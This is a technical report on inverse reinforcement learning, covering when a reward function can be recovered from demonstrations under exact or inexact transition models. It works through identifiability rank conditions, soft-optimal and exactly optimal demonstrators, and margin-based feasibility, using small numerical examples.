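# Recovering reward functions from demonstrations when the transition model is inexact

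## What it means to recover a reward, and how the transition model can be wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent, such as a driver, a foraging animal or a pilot, is trying to achieve from what it does. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation so that pursuing high totals would account for the agent's behaviour. Engineers use IRL when they can demonstrate a task more easily than they can specify a reward for it, and researchers use it to study preferences. Economists work on almost the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe what they believe is the largest published real-world application: a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved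 route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

An action is evidence about a goal only when combined with a belief about what the action leads to. A driver who avoids a bridge may dislike bridges, or may know that this one floods. IRL therefore needs a model of how actions change the world, and in practice researchers estimate this model from data or assume it. How wrong the model can be before the inferred reward becomes useless depends on what counts as recovering the reward and on where the error comes from.

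### Markov decision processes

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with n states and k actions. Each action a has an n-by-n matrix P_a, whose row P_a(i) lists the probabilities of the next state after action a in state i. These matrices make up the transition model. Each state s has a reward R(s), so R is a vector of n numbers. Some later work also lets the reward depend on the action and the next state, which matters once the dynamics change. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its original value.

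A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its value function V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards, and its Q-function Q(s,a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a once and follows π afterwards:

Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ P_a(s,s′) V(s′), summing over next states s′.

Bellman's optimality condition makes it easy to check whether a policy is optimal, because it only requires checking one-step deviations, not comparing the policy with all others. A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, no action has a higher Q-value than the one the policy takes, with Q computed from the policy's own value function. Because the condition covers every state, a policy can earn the maximum expected return and still fail it by choosing badly in states it never reaches, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement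 Learning*.

### The inverse problem

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of inferring the reward from optimal behaviour in an MDP. They proposed using it to teach machines skills by example and to find out what natural systems optimise. The learner knows the entire policy in the simpler versions of their problem, but in the more realistic version it sees only a finite set of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions). Ramachandran and Amir (2007) replaced the single inferred reward with a probability distribution over rewards. Their problem statement assumes that the learner is given the system's dynamics along with the expert's behaviour.

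For finitely many states the problem comes down to linear inequalities. Label the actions so that a1 is whatever the demonstrator does in each state. The demonstrator's values then satisfy V = R + γP_a1 V, which gives V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R, where I is the identity matrix. Put this into the Q-function and compare a1 with some other action a in state i. The immediate reward R(i) cancels, and what remains is

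Q(i,a1) − Q(i,a) = γ (P_a1(i) − P_a(i)) (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write F for the part between γ and R, which this report calls the constraint vector F(a,i). The demonstrated policy is optimal if and only if F(a,i)·R ≥ 0 for every state i and every other action a, which gives n(k − 1) inequalities. A reward is feasible if it satisfies them all. The transition model enters F(a,i) twice, in the difference between two rows and in the inverse, where γP_a1 compounds over all future steps.

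In an example with three states and two actions, a1 leads to the states with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) from everywhere, and a2 with probabilities (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The difference between the rows is (0.3, −0.1, −0.2). Its entries sum to zero and all rows of P_a1 are the same, so multiplying the difference by P_a1 gives zero. This means that after one further step of a1, the state distribution is the same whichever action was taken first. The inverse is the series I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, and only its first term contributes to the product, so each constraint vector is the difference itself, (0.3, −0.1, −0.2).

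The reward (1, 0, 0), under which only state 1 has value, gives a product of 0.3. The reward (1, 2, 0), under which state 2 is worth twice as much as state 1, gives 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Both products are positive, so a1 is optimal under both rewards, even though the best state is state 1 under the first and state 2 under the second.

This is typical of the problem and not specific to these numbers. Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, also satisfies every inequality and makes all policies optimal. Ng and Russell treated this degeneracy as the key issue and addressed it with heuristics that prefer a reward under which the demonstrated policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. These heuristics produce a single answer but don't guarantee that the demonstrator had that reward in mind.

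### Optimal and soft-optimal demonstrators

To infer a reward from behaviour, the learner must assume how the reward determines the demonstrator's behaviour. Ng and Russell assume the demonstrator is exactly optimal. Real demonstrators make mistakes, and under this assumption a single mistake can leave no non-trivial reward that fits the demonstrations.

The main alternative is a soft-optimal expert, which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. At each step the bonus is λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. The resulting policy takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where Q is now a "soft" Q-function:

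Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ P_a(s,s′) V(s′), with V(s′) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s′,a′)/λ), summing over actions a′.

The log-sum replaces the maximum in the ordinary equation. The expert approaches exact optimality as λ shrinks towards zero, and uniformly random choice as λ grows. In between, it takes every action sometimes and actions with higher soft Q-values more often. Skalse and Abate note that the expert may favour an action with a lower ordinary Q-value, because the entropy bonus also affects how it values the future. They separately treat the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, which applies the same exponential rule to ordinary optimal Q-values. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) described the soft-optimal formulation as the most popular one at the time.

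Economists derive the same formula by assuming a fully optimal agent who receives a small payoff shock for each action in each period, which the observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts give identical action probabilities when the shocks have a suitable distribution and scale, so they cannot be distinguished using any number of demonstrations. Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' account because it is hard to see why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy. The choice makes no difference when recovering R from behaviour in the same environment.

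Soft-optimal behaviour carries more information about the reward than exactly optimal behaviour does. In the three-state example, take γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1. An exactly optimal demonstrator always chooses a1 under either reward. A soft-optimal one chooses it about 94 per cent of the time under (1, 0, 0) and about 71 per cent under (1, 2, 0), so a learner who knows λ can tell the two rewards apart by counting how often a1 is chosen. But the learner can infer only the size of the product from this count. The reward (3, 6, 0) has the same product as (1, 0, 0), 0.3, and so also yields 94 per cent.

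Neither demonstrator model describes people well. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people's discounting of the future follows a differently shaped curve, and that people respond to risk in ways both models leave out. Errors in the demonstrator model are separate from errors in the transition model, but the two can compound each other. Most of the theorems on transition error assume a fixed and correct demonstrator model.

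### What counts as recovery

Papers on IRL use "recovering the reward" for at least three different achievements. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them using two functions. The function f represents the data source and maps a reward to observable behaviour, while g represents the intended use and maps a reward to whatever the user wants to compute. If the true reward is R, a learner with unlimited data can end up with any reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R). The data suffice for the intended use if g(R′) = g(R) for every such R′, even if the rewards themselves differ.

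The least demanding goal is to find a feasible reward for the true environment, meaning one under which the demonstrated policy is optimal given the actual transition probabilities P. Komanduru and Honorio take this as the basic objective of IRL. When the dynamics are known exactly, the learner only has to solve the inequalities and avoid the zero reward. With an estimated model P̂, the learner solves the inequalities built from P̂, but the solution may not satisfy those built from P. Even a reward that is feasible under P has limited use. A learner that already knows the whole policy could just copy it in the same environment, and a feasible reward can have ties, so that a quite different policy is also optimal.

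Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that imitating an expert does not require recovering the expert's reward. Their algorithm outputs a policy whose performance under the expert's unknown reward is close to the expert's, but they note that it may not recover that reward.

For transfer, the recovered reward should also lead to the right behaviour under dynamics other than those of the demonstrations. Add to the three-state example an action a3 that always leads to state 2. The constraint vector for a1 against a3 is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.6, −0.7, 0.1). Under the reward (1, 0, 0) the product is 0.6, so a1 is still best. Under (1, 2, 0) it is 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.8, so a3 is better. Suppose the demonstrator's reward was (1, 0, 0) and the learner recovered (1, 2, 0), which fits exactly optimal demonstrations in the original environment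 equally well. An agent that optimises the learner's reward in the enlarged environment will always choose a3. Under the demonstrator's reward, it will earn nothing after the first step, whereas a1 would have earned 0.6 per step on average.

Skalse and Abate prove that if rewards may depend on the next state, no amount of behaviour from any of the standard demonstrators under one transition function can guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies under a different one. The result concerns guarantees over all possible rewards, so particular rewards and particular changes in the transition function can still be harmless. Rawat and Rust point to work in econometrics that identifies classes of predictions that hold despite the ambiguity.

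The most demanding goal is to recover the intended reward, the one the demonstrator is pursuing, up to changes that make no difference. Ramachandran and Amir meant this when they called knowledge of the rewards a goal in itself, as when one wants to learn a person's preferences. Adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, makes no difference because it preserves the optimal policies in any environment of the kind described here. Potential shaping, which adds a term built from an arbitrary function of the state, preserves them only while the dynamics stay the same.

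An intended reward known up to a constant and a positive scale therefore transfers to every environment. But a reward can transfer to one particular environment without being the intended one. For example, the reward (1, 0.2, 0) keeps a1 ahead of a2 and a3, with products 0.28 and 0.46, even though it differs from the intended reward (1, 0, 0).

A reward that fits the data well may still not be the expert's immediate payoff. Rawat and Rust observe that, for a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1, one can always use the logarithm of the observed action probabilities as the reward. This reward reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly, but it mixes the immediate payoff with the expert's expectations about the future, which depend on the old dynamics.

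### Where transition error comes from

Transition error is the difference between the learner's model P̂ and the true P. One can measure it by the largest absolute difference in any single entry, or by Δ, the largest sum of absolute differences across any row. The error's origin matters as well as its size, because the remedy depends on the origin.

Sampling noise is the most benign source of model error. Suppose a learner knows a1 exactly and has seen a2 ten times, with three arrivals in state 1, five in state 2 and two in state 3. Its estimate for a2 is (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) instead of the true (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), so the largest entry error is 0.1 and Δ is 0.2. The estimated constraint vector becomes (0.3, −0.2, −0.1). The learner now wrongly accepts the reward (1, 0, 2), because the estimated product is 0.1. The true product is −0.1, so a2 is the better action under that reward. The learner also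 rejects (1, 2, 0), which is feasible. The reward (1, 0, 0) keeps its product of 0.3. How much model error is tolerable therefore depends on the margin, which measures how much better the demonstrated action is than the alternatives under a given reward.

More observations solve this problem. An error of 0.1 in the middle entry is well within one standard deviation after ten observations, but more than six standard deviations after a thousand. However, an exactly optimal demonstrator in this example never takes a2, so even long demonstrations contain no information about where a2 leads. That information must come from exploration, other agents or prior knowledge. The soft-optimal expert with reward (1, 0, 0), by contrast, takes a2 about 6 per cent of the time, so a thousand steps give about 60 observations of it.

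Other errors persist however much data the learner has. If an engineer fits the model to a simulator in which a2 has probabilities (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), a million simulated steps will give the wrong probabilities to three decimal places. More data also won't fix a model that lumps distinct states together or assumes the wrong functional form. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists an incomplete model among the extensions to the standard problem that methods have to handle. Skalse and Abate show that, under the standard demonstrator models, if the assumed transition function differs at all from the actual one, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies. This too is a worst case over all rewards. In the example, the wrong model causes an error for (1, 0, 2) but not for (1, 0, 0).

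The error can also lie with the demonstrator, who may act under different dynamics or on false beliefs about the shared ones. A person who guides a robot arm through a task may plan around the limits of a human arm, and a commuter may choose a route based on last year's roadworks. With the same numbers as before but the roles swapped, the learner knows P exactly. The demonstrator wants (1, 0, 2) but believes that a2 leads to the states with probabilities (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), and so chooses a1. The learner computes the true product, −0.1, and rules out the reward the demonstrator is pursuing. Since the learner's model of the dynamics is already exact, improving it cannot help. To keep the intended reward among the candidates, the learner would have to use the demonstrator's mistaken model.

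Here the goals conflict. The demonstrated policy is not optimal in the true environment under the intended reward, so a learner that accepts only rewards feasible for the true environment cannot recover the intended one. A method proven to find a feasible reward may therefore fail, by design, to find the intended reward.

Economists usually close this gap by assuming rational expectations, which means that agents' subjective beliefs about transitions match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption, but it is tempting because without it there are far more unknowns than behaviour can determine. With n states and k actions, they count 1 + n(k − 1) + n²k unknowns for the discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs, against n(k − 1) free numbers in the observed policy. For three states and two actions, that is 22 against 3. Behaviour alone cannot determine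 both beliefs and rewards, but outside knowledge of one can sometimes reveal the other. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis servers in which the reward is hardly in doubt (1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it). With the reward fixed and some restrictions on the form of beliefs, the researchers could infer what players believed about their chances from where they aimed their serves.

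## Checking what exact dynamics would allow

Before working out how much an inexact transition model distorts the recovered reward, a researcher should find out how closely the reward could be recovered with an exact one. If very different rewards still fit when the learner knows both the transition model P and the demonstrator's policy exactly, more data won't separate them, and the researcher has to change the experiment or assume more about the reward. Most versions of this test use only the transition matrices and the discount factors, so the researcher can run them on a planned experiment before collecting any demonstrations.

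This is a reasonable idealisation for a soft-optimal expert. The expert has a nonzero chance of taking every action in each state, so if it can reach every state from every other, one infinitely long trajectory is enough to determine both the policy and the transition probabilities.

### One free number per state

Let the reward r(s,a) depend on both the state and the action. In terms of the soft Q-function and the soft value V, the soft-optimal expert's action probabilities are

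π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Since Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

The learner can observe the policy and the transition probabilities but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that behaviour reveals nothing about V at all. Put any function v in its place, and

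r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

is a reward under which the observed policy is soft-optimal and v is the value function.

For the proof, let V now be the soft value function of the reward built from v, and let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ. Substituting the reward into the soft Bellman equation leaves

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ Σ P(s′|s,a) g(s′)), with the outer sum over actions.

In the state where g is smallest, the right-hand side is at least exp(γ min g). So min g ≥ γ min g, and because γ is below 1, min g cannot be negative. The same argument in the state where g is largest shows that max g cannot be positive. Therefore g is zero everywhere and V = v.

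Counting dimensions gives the same result. A reward consists of nk numbers, but a policy has only n(k − 1) free numbers because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n undetermined numbers, the values of v. One of these degrees of freedom is harmless, since raising v by c in every state just adds (1 − γ)c to every reward. The other n − 1 change the reward by more than a constant.

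Any two rewards of this form differ by a potential shaping term, u(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) u(s′), for some function u. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping preserves optimal policies. Cao and colleagues showed the converse for a soft-optimal expert under fixed dynamics, that two rewards compatible with the same policy can differ only by shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to general state and action spaces, where the learner also can't determine the reward in situations that the expert reaches with probability zero.

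In the three-state example, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the expert with reward (1, 0, 0) takes a1 about 94 per cent of the time in every state, so λ log π is −0.0065 for a1 and −0.2765 for a2. Choosing v = 0 gives these numbers as the reward, which describes a demonstrator who is indifferent between the states and dislikes a2. Choosing v = (1, 0, 0) subtracts a further 0.54 for a1 and 0.27 for a2, which cancels the difference between the actions and leaves (1, 0, 0) minus a constant. Choosing v = (3, 6, 0) likewise gives (3, 6, 0) minus a constant.

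All three rewards explain the behaviour perfectly, but they transfer differently to new dynamics. An agent with the first reward will take a1 94 per cent of the time under any dynamics, even if a2 now leads straight to state 1. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy IRL methods implicitly use a constant v. These methods weight each trajectory by the exponential of its total reward, which in a stochastic environment amounts to assuming that the demonstrator doesn't look ahead.

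All of this assumes λ is known. If it isn't, the policy doesn't determine the scale of the reward either, because multiplying λ, r and v by the same positive number leaves the policy unchanged.

### What an exactly optimal expert leaves open

An exactly optimal expert reveals much less. The same rearrangement gives

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − h(s,a),

where h(s,a) is the amount by which action a falls short of the best action. The learner knows that h is zero for the demonstrated action and non-negative for the others. For a soft-optimal expert the action frequencies would supply the missing numbers. Here each of the n(k − 1) equations has turned into an inequality, and the compatible rewards occupy all nk dimensions.

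With state-only rewards in the three-state example, the soft-optimal expert's action frequencies confine the reward to a plane, whereas the exactly optimal expert's behaviour narrows it only to half of the space. The geometry of the optimality inequalities determines how much model error a reward can tolerate. If the reward may depend on the action, a reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator does and 0 for anything else is always a trivial solution.

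More environments also help when the expert is exactly optimal. Cao and colleagues cite work by Amin and Singh in which the researcher observes such an expert in several suitably chosen environments and recovers a state-only reward up to a constant and a positive scale. The rank conditions below apply to soft-optimal experts.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

One way to remove the freedom is to assume that the reward depends on the state alone. The formula for r(s,a) must then give the same result for every action. Equating a1 with some other action a gives

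λ log(π(a1|s)/π(a|s)) = γ (P_a1(s) − P_a(s)) v.

There are n(k − 1) such equations in the n unknowns v(1), …, v(n), and the learner can compute the left-hand side from observed frequencies. The row differences P_a1(s) − P_a(s) form the rows of a matrix D. Each row sums to zero, so D sends every constant vector to zero and its rank is at most n − 1. If the rank is n − 1, the equations determine v, and therefore the reward, up to a constant.

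If the rank is lower, D also sends some non-constant w to zero. Adding w to v changes the reward by (I − γP_a1)w, which is non-constant because I − γP_a1 is invertible and maps the constants onto the constants. Cao and colleagues thus show that a state-only reward is identifiable exactly when D has rank n − 1.

In the three-state example, the two actions have the same effect from every state, so all three rows of D are (0.3, −0.1, −0.2). D therefore has rank 1, and the example fails the test, which requires rank 2. D sends (1, 3, 0) to zero, since 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so the learner can add any multiple of (1, 3, 0) to the reward without changing the fit. Adding it twice to (1, 0, 0) gives (3, 6, 0), which is why the two fit equally well. Subtracting it once gives (0, −3, 0), which also fits, although it gives state 1 no reward and penalizes state 2.

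If only a2 in state 2 changes, and it now leads to the three states with probabilities (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the second row of D becomes (0.1, 0.1, −0.2), which is not a multiple of the other two. The rank is then 2, and the example passes. The expert with reward (1, 0, 0) now takes a1 about 94 per cent of the time in states 1 and 3 and about 72 per cent of the time in state 2. Solving the equations with v(3) set to zero gives v = (1, 0.027, 0), and substituting this into the formula returns (1, 0, 0) plus a constant. An expert with reward (3, 6, 0) would still take a1 94 per cent of the time in states 1 and 3, but more than 99.9 per cent of the time in state 2.

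The test assumes that the reward is state-only, which behaviour can refute but not confirm. If the equations have no solution, no state-only reward fits. Cao and colleagues suggest using a least-squares v in that case, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions small. But a solution can exist even when the assumption is false. Suppose the demonstrator's reward in the modified environment doesn't depend on the state and is 0.27 lower for a2 than for a1. The demonstrator then takes a1 94 per cent of the time in every state. The equations have the solution v = (1.5, 1.5, 0), so the learner wrongly concludes that states 1 and 2 are each worth 1.5 more than state 3.

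Fu, Luo and Levine proposed a version of a simpler condition in 2018, and Cao and colleagues made it precise, but it is easy to misapply. Two states are linked if both can follow from a common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. With deterministic transitions, a state-only reward is identifiable exactly when all states are linked, because each row of D contains either only zeros or a 1 and a −1, which force v to be equal in two linked states. With random transitions, the equivalence also requires each state to have as many linearly independent actions as possible next states. The three-state example fails this second requirement. All its states are linked, because each can follow from any state, but it has only two actions to separate three possible next states. Adding the action a3, which always leads to state 2, would supply the missing independent row.

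Economists have another way to remove the freedom, which Kang credits to Magnac and Thesmar. They assume that they know the reward of one anchor action in every state, for example that doing nothing pays zero. Writing the formula for the anchor action a0 gives

(I − γP_a0) v = r(·,a0) − λ log π(a0|·),

and since this matrix is always invertible, v is unique whatever the dynamics. The method never fails a rank test, but behaviour can't show whether the anchor is right. If the learner in the original example fixes the reward of a1 at zero, it will recover a reward of −0.27 for a2 in every state, although the demonstrator wants (1, 0, 0).

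### Deterministic tasks with a known end

The count of n free numbers applies to an expert who acts forever. When a task ends after a known number of steps and the reward doesn't change over time, the expert's policy depends on how much time is left, which gives extra equations. In the last step there is no future to consider, so the action frequencies in each state directly give the differences between the actions' rewards.

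Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) analyze the deterministic case in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assuming a fixed starting state and a soft-optimal expert. Each feasible trajectory then has a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the ratio of two trajectories' frequencies gives the difference between their totals. They call this weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means the learner can also recover the reward of each state-action pair, up to one shared constant.

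Without discounting, each trajectory's total reward gives one linear equation in the individual rewards, whose coefficients are the numbers of times the trajectory visits each state-action pair. The rewards can be recovered if enough of these equations are independent. Whether they are depends on the graph that has a point for every state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. Kim and colleagues prove that if this graph has a path from every point to every other, strong identifiability is possible exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. Equivalently, for some number of steps T0, the agent can reach every pair in exactly T0 steps from some starting pair. A horizon of 2T0 is then long enough.

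When a graph is periodic, demonstrations may not reveal the whole reward function. For example, a piece that moves one square up, down, left or right on a chessboard alternates between black and white squares, so all trajectories from a given square are on white at the same times. A bonus for white squares adds the same amount to the total reward of each trajectory, so it doesn't affect behaviour and can't be inferred from it. If the piece can also stay put on even one square, the graph becomes aperiodic and the problem disappears. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer a mouse's preferences to build a maze in which the mouse can stay where it is. Their test for aperiodicity computes the greatest common divisor of the graph's cycle lengths, in time proportional to the number of arrows.

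The horizon need not be very long. Cao and colleagues give an example in which state A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. The cycles have lengths 2 and 3, and a horizon of 7 is enough.

Random transitions can rule out even weak identifiability. If every action leads to a uniformly random state, a soft-optimal expert will act uniformly at random, even if one state's reward is 10 higher than the rest. Kim and colleagues use this counterexample and leave the general stochastic case open. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to stochastic environments where the number of independent actions in each state is at least the number of possible next states, provided the learner knows the reward at the end of the task. They also show that the full ambiguity in the reward returns if the reward may vary from step to step.

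### Two environments with one reward

A researcher who doesn't want to restrict the reward can observe it at work in two environments. Suppose two soft-optimal experts share a reward r(s,a) but face transition matrices P¹ and P² and discount factors γ1 and γ2. The formula applies to each of them, with separate value functions v¹ and v². Since both versions must give the same reward, for every action a

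(I − γ1P¹_a) v¹ − (I − γ2P²_a) v² = λ log π²(a|·) − λ log π¹(a|·).

The right-hand side comes from observed behaviour. Stacking these equations over all actions gives nk equations in 2n unknowns. Raising v¹ by c/(1 − γ1) and v² by c/(1 − γ2) everywhere adds c to both sides of the comparison, so the equations still hold and the matrix on the left has rank at most 2n − 1.

If the rank is exactly 2n − 1, this is the only freedom, so the learner knows v¹, and therefore the reward, up to a constant. If the rank is lower, the equations also permit some other pair of changes (w¹, w²). In such a pair w¹ cannot be constant, because w² would then have to be the matching constant, which gives the pair already counted. So the reward can change by more than a constant while both experts' behaviour stays the same. This rank condition comes from *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts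 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022), and is equivalent to an earlier condition of Cao and colleagues but much easier to check. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes failure in terms of shaping, with the reward unidentifiable if one potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same shaped reward.

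The original and modified versions of the three-state example, with γ = 0.9 in both, give a rank of 4, one short of the required 2n − 1 = 5. Action a1 has the same transitions in both, so its equations force w¹ = w² = w. The a2 equations then require P¹_a2 w = P²_a2 w. These matrices differ only in the row for state 2, by (−0.2, 0.2, 0), so w need only be equal in states 1 and 2, which leaves two free directions. If the transition probabilities for a2 in state 3 also change in the second environment, to (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), w must be equal in states 2 and 3 as well, and the rank reaches 5. The modified environment alone was enough for a state-only reward, but a reward that may also depend on the action needs this further change.

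Rolland and colleagues ran the test on 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was 35, as required, every time. Random matrices are an easy case because they almost never contain the coincidences that lower the rank. Their grid of 100 cells is more informative. The agent moves as intended except that, with some probability, it goes to a random neighbouring cell. Two such grids, with slip probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, pass the test even when both experts have the same discount factor, and the recovered reward matches the true one up to a constant.

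Anyone who implements their method should take the last step from the formula for r(s,a) above, because the published pseudocode reverses the signs of the v terms. The pseudocode also inverts a matrix that is singular whenever the test succeeds, so a pseudo-inverse is necessary. The test can also pass only narrowly, so rank tests on estimated matrices need a safety margin.

The result assumes that both experts have the same r(s,a). With fixed dynamics, letting the reward also depend on the next state adds nothing, because one can replace that reward with its expected value given the state and action. This replacement fails across two environments with different dynamics. If arriving in state 1 gives a reward of 1, the expected reward for an action depends on how often it leads to state 1, which differs between the environments. Skalse and Abate therefore keep the next state in the reward,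 and find ambiguity that the analysis of Cao and colleagues doesn't cover.

### Two discount factors

It can also be enough to watch a patient and an impatient expert in the same environment. With P¹ = P² = P, the changes that the equations permit satisfy

w¹ − w² = P_a (γ1w¹ − γ2w²) for every action a.

The left-hand side doesn't depend on a, so the right-hand side can't either, and D must send γ1w¹ − γ2w² to zero. If D has rank n − 1, this combination is a constant, c. Then w¹ − w² also equals c, and the two equations together imply that w¹ and w² are both constant. The condition is therefore the same as for a state-only reward from a single expert, as Rolland and colleagues point out. The original three-state example fails this condition, but the version with a2 changed in state 2 satisfies it. However, the learner has to know both discount factors, which is a demanding assumption when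 the experts are people.

### Rewards built from known features

Researchers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as distance travelled or fuel used, so that r(s,a) = w·f(s,a) with unknown weights w. Setting this sum equal to the formula for the first expert adds another nk equations and d unknowns, bringing the number of unknowns to 2n + d. Rolland and colleagues require the features to be linearly independent. If some combination of features is constant everywhere, the learner can recover the reward up to a constant when the enlarged matrix has rank 2n + d − 1. If no combination is constant, a rank of 2n + d lets the learner recover the reward exactly.

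The same algebra works for one expert, with n + d unknowns instead of 2n + d. If the reward depends only on the state, the features are indicators for the n states, so d = n and the required rank is 2n − 1. The matrix has this rank exactly when D has rank n − 1.

### Variables that the agent cannot influence

Adding experts doesn't always help. Many models include an exogenous variable, such as the weather or a market price, which may affect everything else but whose next value depends only on its current one. Rolland and colleagues prove that in such a model an unrestricted reward can't be identified from any number of experts, even if the variable behaves differently in each expert's environment.

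For example, adding a bonus to the reward on every rainy day doesn't change the agent's choices. The agent can't change how often it rains, so the bonus raises the value of all its options equally. This holds in every environment where the agent can't control the rain, however often it rains. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state doesn't remove the ambiguity, since the bonus also depends only on the state. The ambiguity matters only if the recovered reward is later given to an agent that can influence the rain.

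Rolland and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of corporate investment. A firm chooses how much to invest, given its capital and an exogenous productivity level. Each of these takes 20 values, so there are 400 states. They use two environments that differ in how strongly productivity fluctuates. The rank is 552, against the 799 that identifiability requires. A separate bonus for each productivity level accounts for only 20 of the 248 free directions. The others presumably arise because the two environments are otherwise so similar.

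They then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of output, capital after depreciation, and investment. The rank of the enlarged matrix is 803, which is 2n + d for n = 400 and d = 3, and they recover the weights (1, 1, −1) exactly. This is possible because the assumed form of the reward rules out a separate bonus for productivity. If the firm's owners valued high productivity for its own sake, the firm would behave the same way, and the method would return the same three weights.

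## Testing separability and computing the margin

When the expert is exactly optimal, the learner has only inequalities that the reward must satisfy. A reward remains valid under errors in the transition model only if it satisfies these inequalities by a margin. When the reward depends only on the state, a single linear program computes this margin.

### The constraint vectors

As derived earlier, the demonstrated policy is optimal exactly when F(a,i)·R ≥ 0 for every state i and every other action a, with

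F(a,i) = (P_a1(i) − P_a(i)) (I − γP_a1)^(-1).

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) starts from the same inequalities. If they are all strict, a1 is the only optimal policy.

Row s of the inverse matrix lists the expected discounted number of visits to each state by an agent that starts in s and always takes a1. Entry j of F(a,i) is therefore the number of extra discounted visits the expert makes to state j, from the next step onwards, by taking a1 instead of a once in state i.

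Take two states and γ = 0.5. Action a1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.9 from both states. Action a2 leads there with probability 0.5 from state 1 and 0.8 from state 2. The row differences are (0.4, −0.4) and (0.1, −0.1), and the inverse matrix has rows (1.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 1.1). As in the three-state example, a1 has the same effect from every state, so multiplying by the inverse leaves both differences unchanged. The constraint vectors are

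F(a2,1) = (0.4, −0.4) and F(a2,2) = (0.1, −0.1).

Both inequalities reduce to R(1) ≥ R(2). In state 1, the expert's choice gains 0.4 discounted visits to state 1 and loses 0.4 to state 2. Gains and losses always balance because the discounted visits from any starting state total 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 here. The entries of every constraint vector therefore sum to zero.

### Three regimes

Komanduru and Honorio treat the n(k − 1) constraint vectors as points in n-dimensional space. A reward R fits the demonstrated policy if all the points lie on the plane through the origin perpendicular to R or on one side of it. Whether such a plane exists depends on where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the points, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

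They distinguish three regimes. In regime 1 the origin is in the interior of the hull, and no nonzero reward fits. In regime 2 it is on the boundary, and some nonzero rewards fit, but each leaves at least one alternative exactly as good as a1. In regime 3 the origin is outside the hull, and some reward makes a1 strictly better than every alternative in every state.

Taken literally, regime 1 never occurs. The entries of each constraint vector sum to zero, so any nonzero constant reward satisfies every constraint with equality. The points therefore all lie in the (n − 1)-dimensional subspace of vectors whose entries sum to zero, and a set within that subspace has no interior in n dimensions. The classification works if "interior" and "boundary" are defined relative to that subspace and rewards that differ by a constant count as the same. Regime 1 then means that only constant rewards fit.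 Komanduru and Honorio themselves later use the fact that differences between transition rows lie in this subspace, in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

For two states the subspace is a line, and the first entry of each constraint vector gives its position. The two points in the example lie at 0.4 and 0.1, on the same side of the origin, so the problem is in regime 3. If a2 instead led from state 2 to state 1 with probability 0.95, the second point would move to −0.05. The expert's choice in state 1 would then require R(1) ≥ R(2) and its choice in state 2 R(2) ≥ R(1), so only constant rewards would fit. The uncorrected classification puts this modified problem in regime 2, because every point of a line segment in a plane is a boundary point.

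The correction also affects the claim that, in regime 3, infinitely many rewards fit even after ignoring scale. With two states, every fitting reward is a positive multiple of (1, 0) plus a constant. The claim holds with three or more states.

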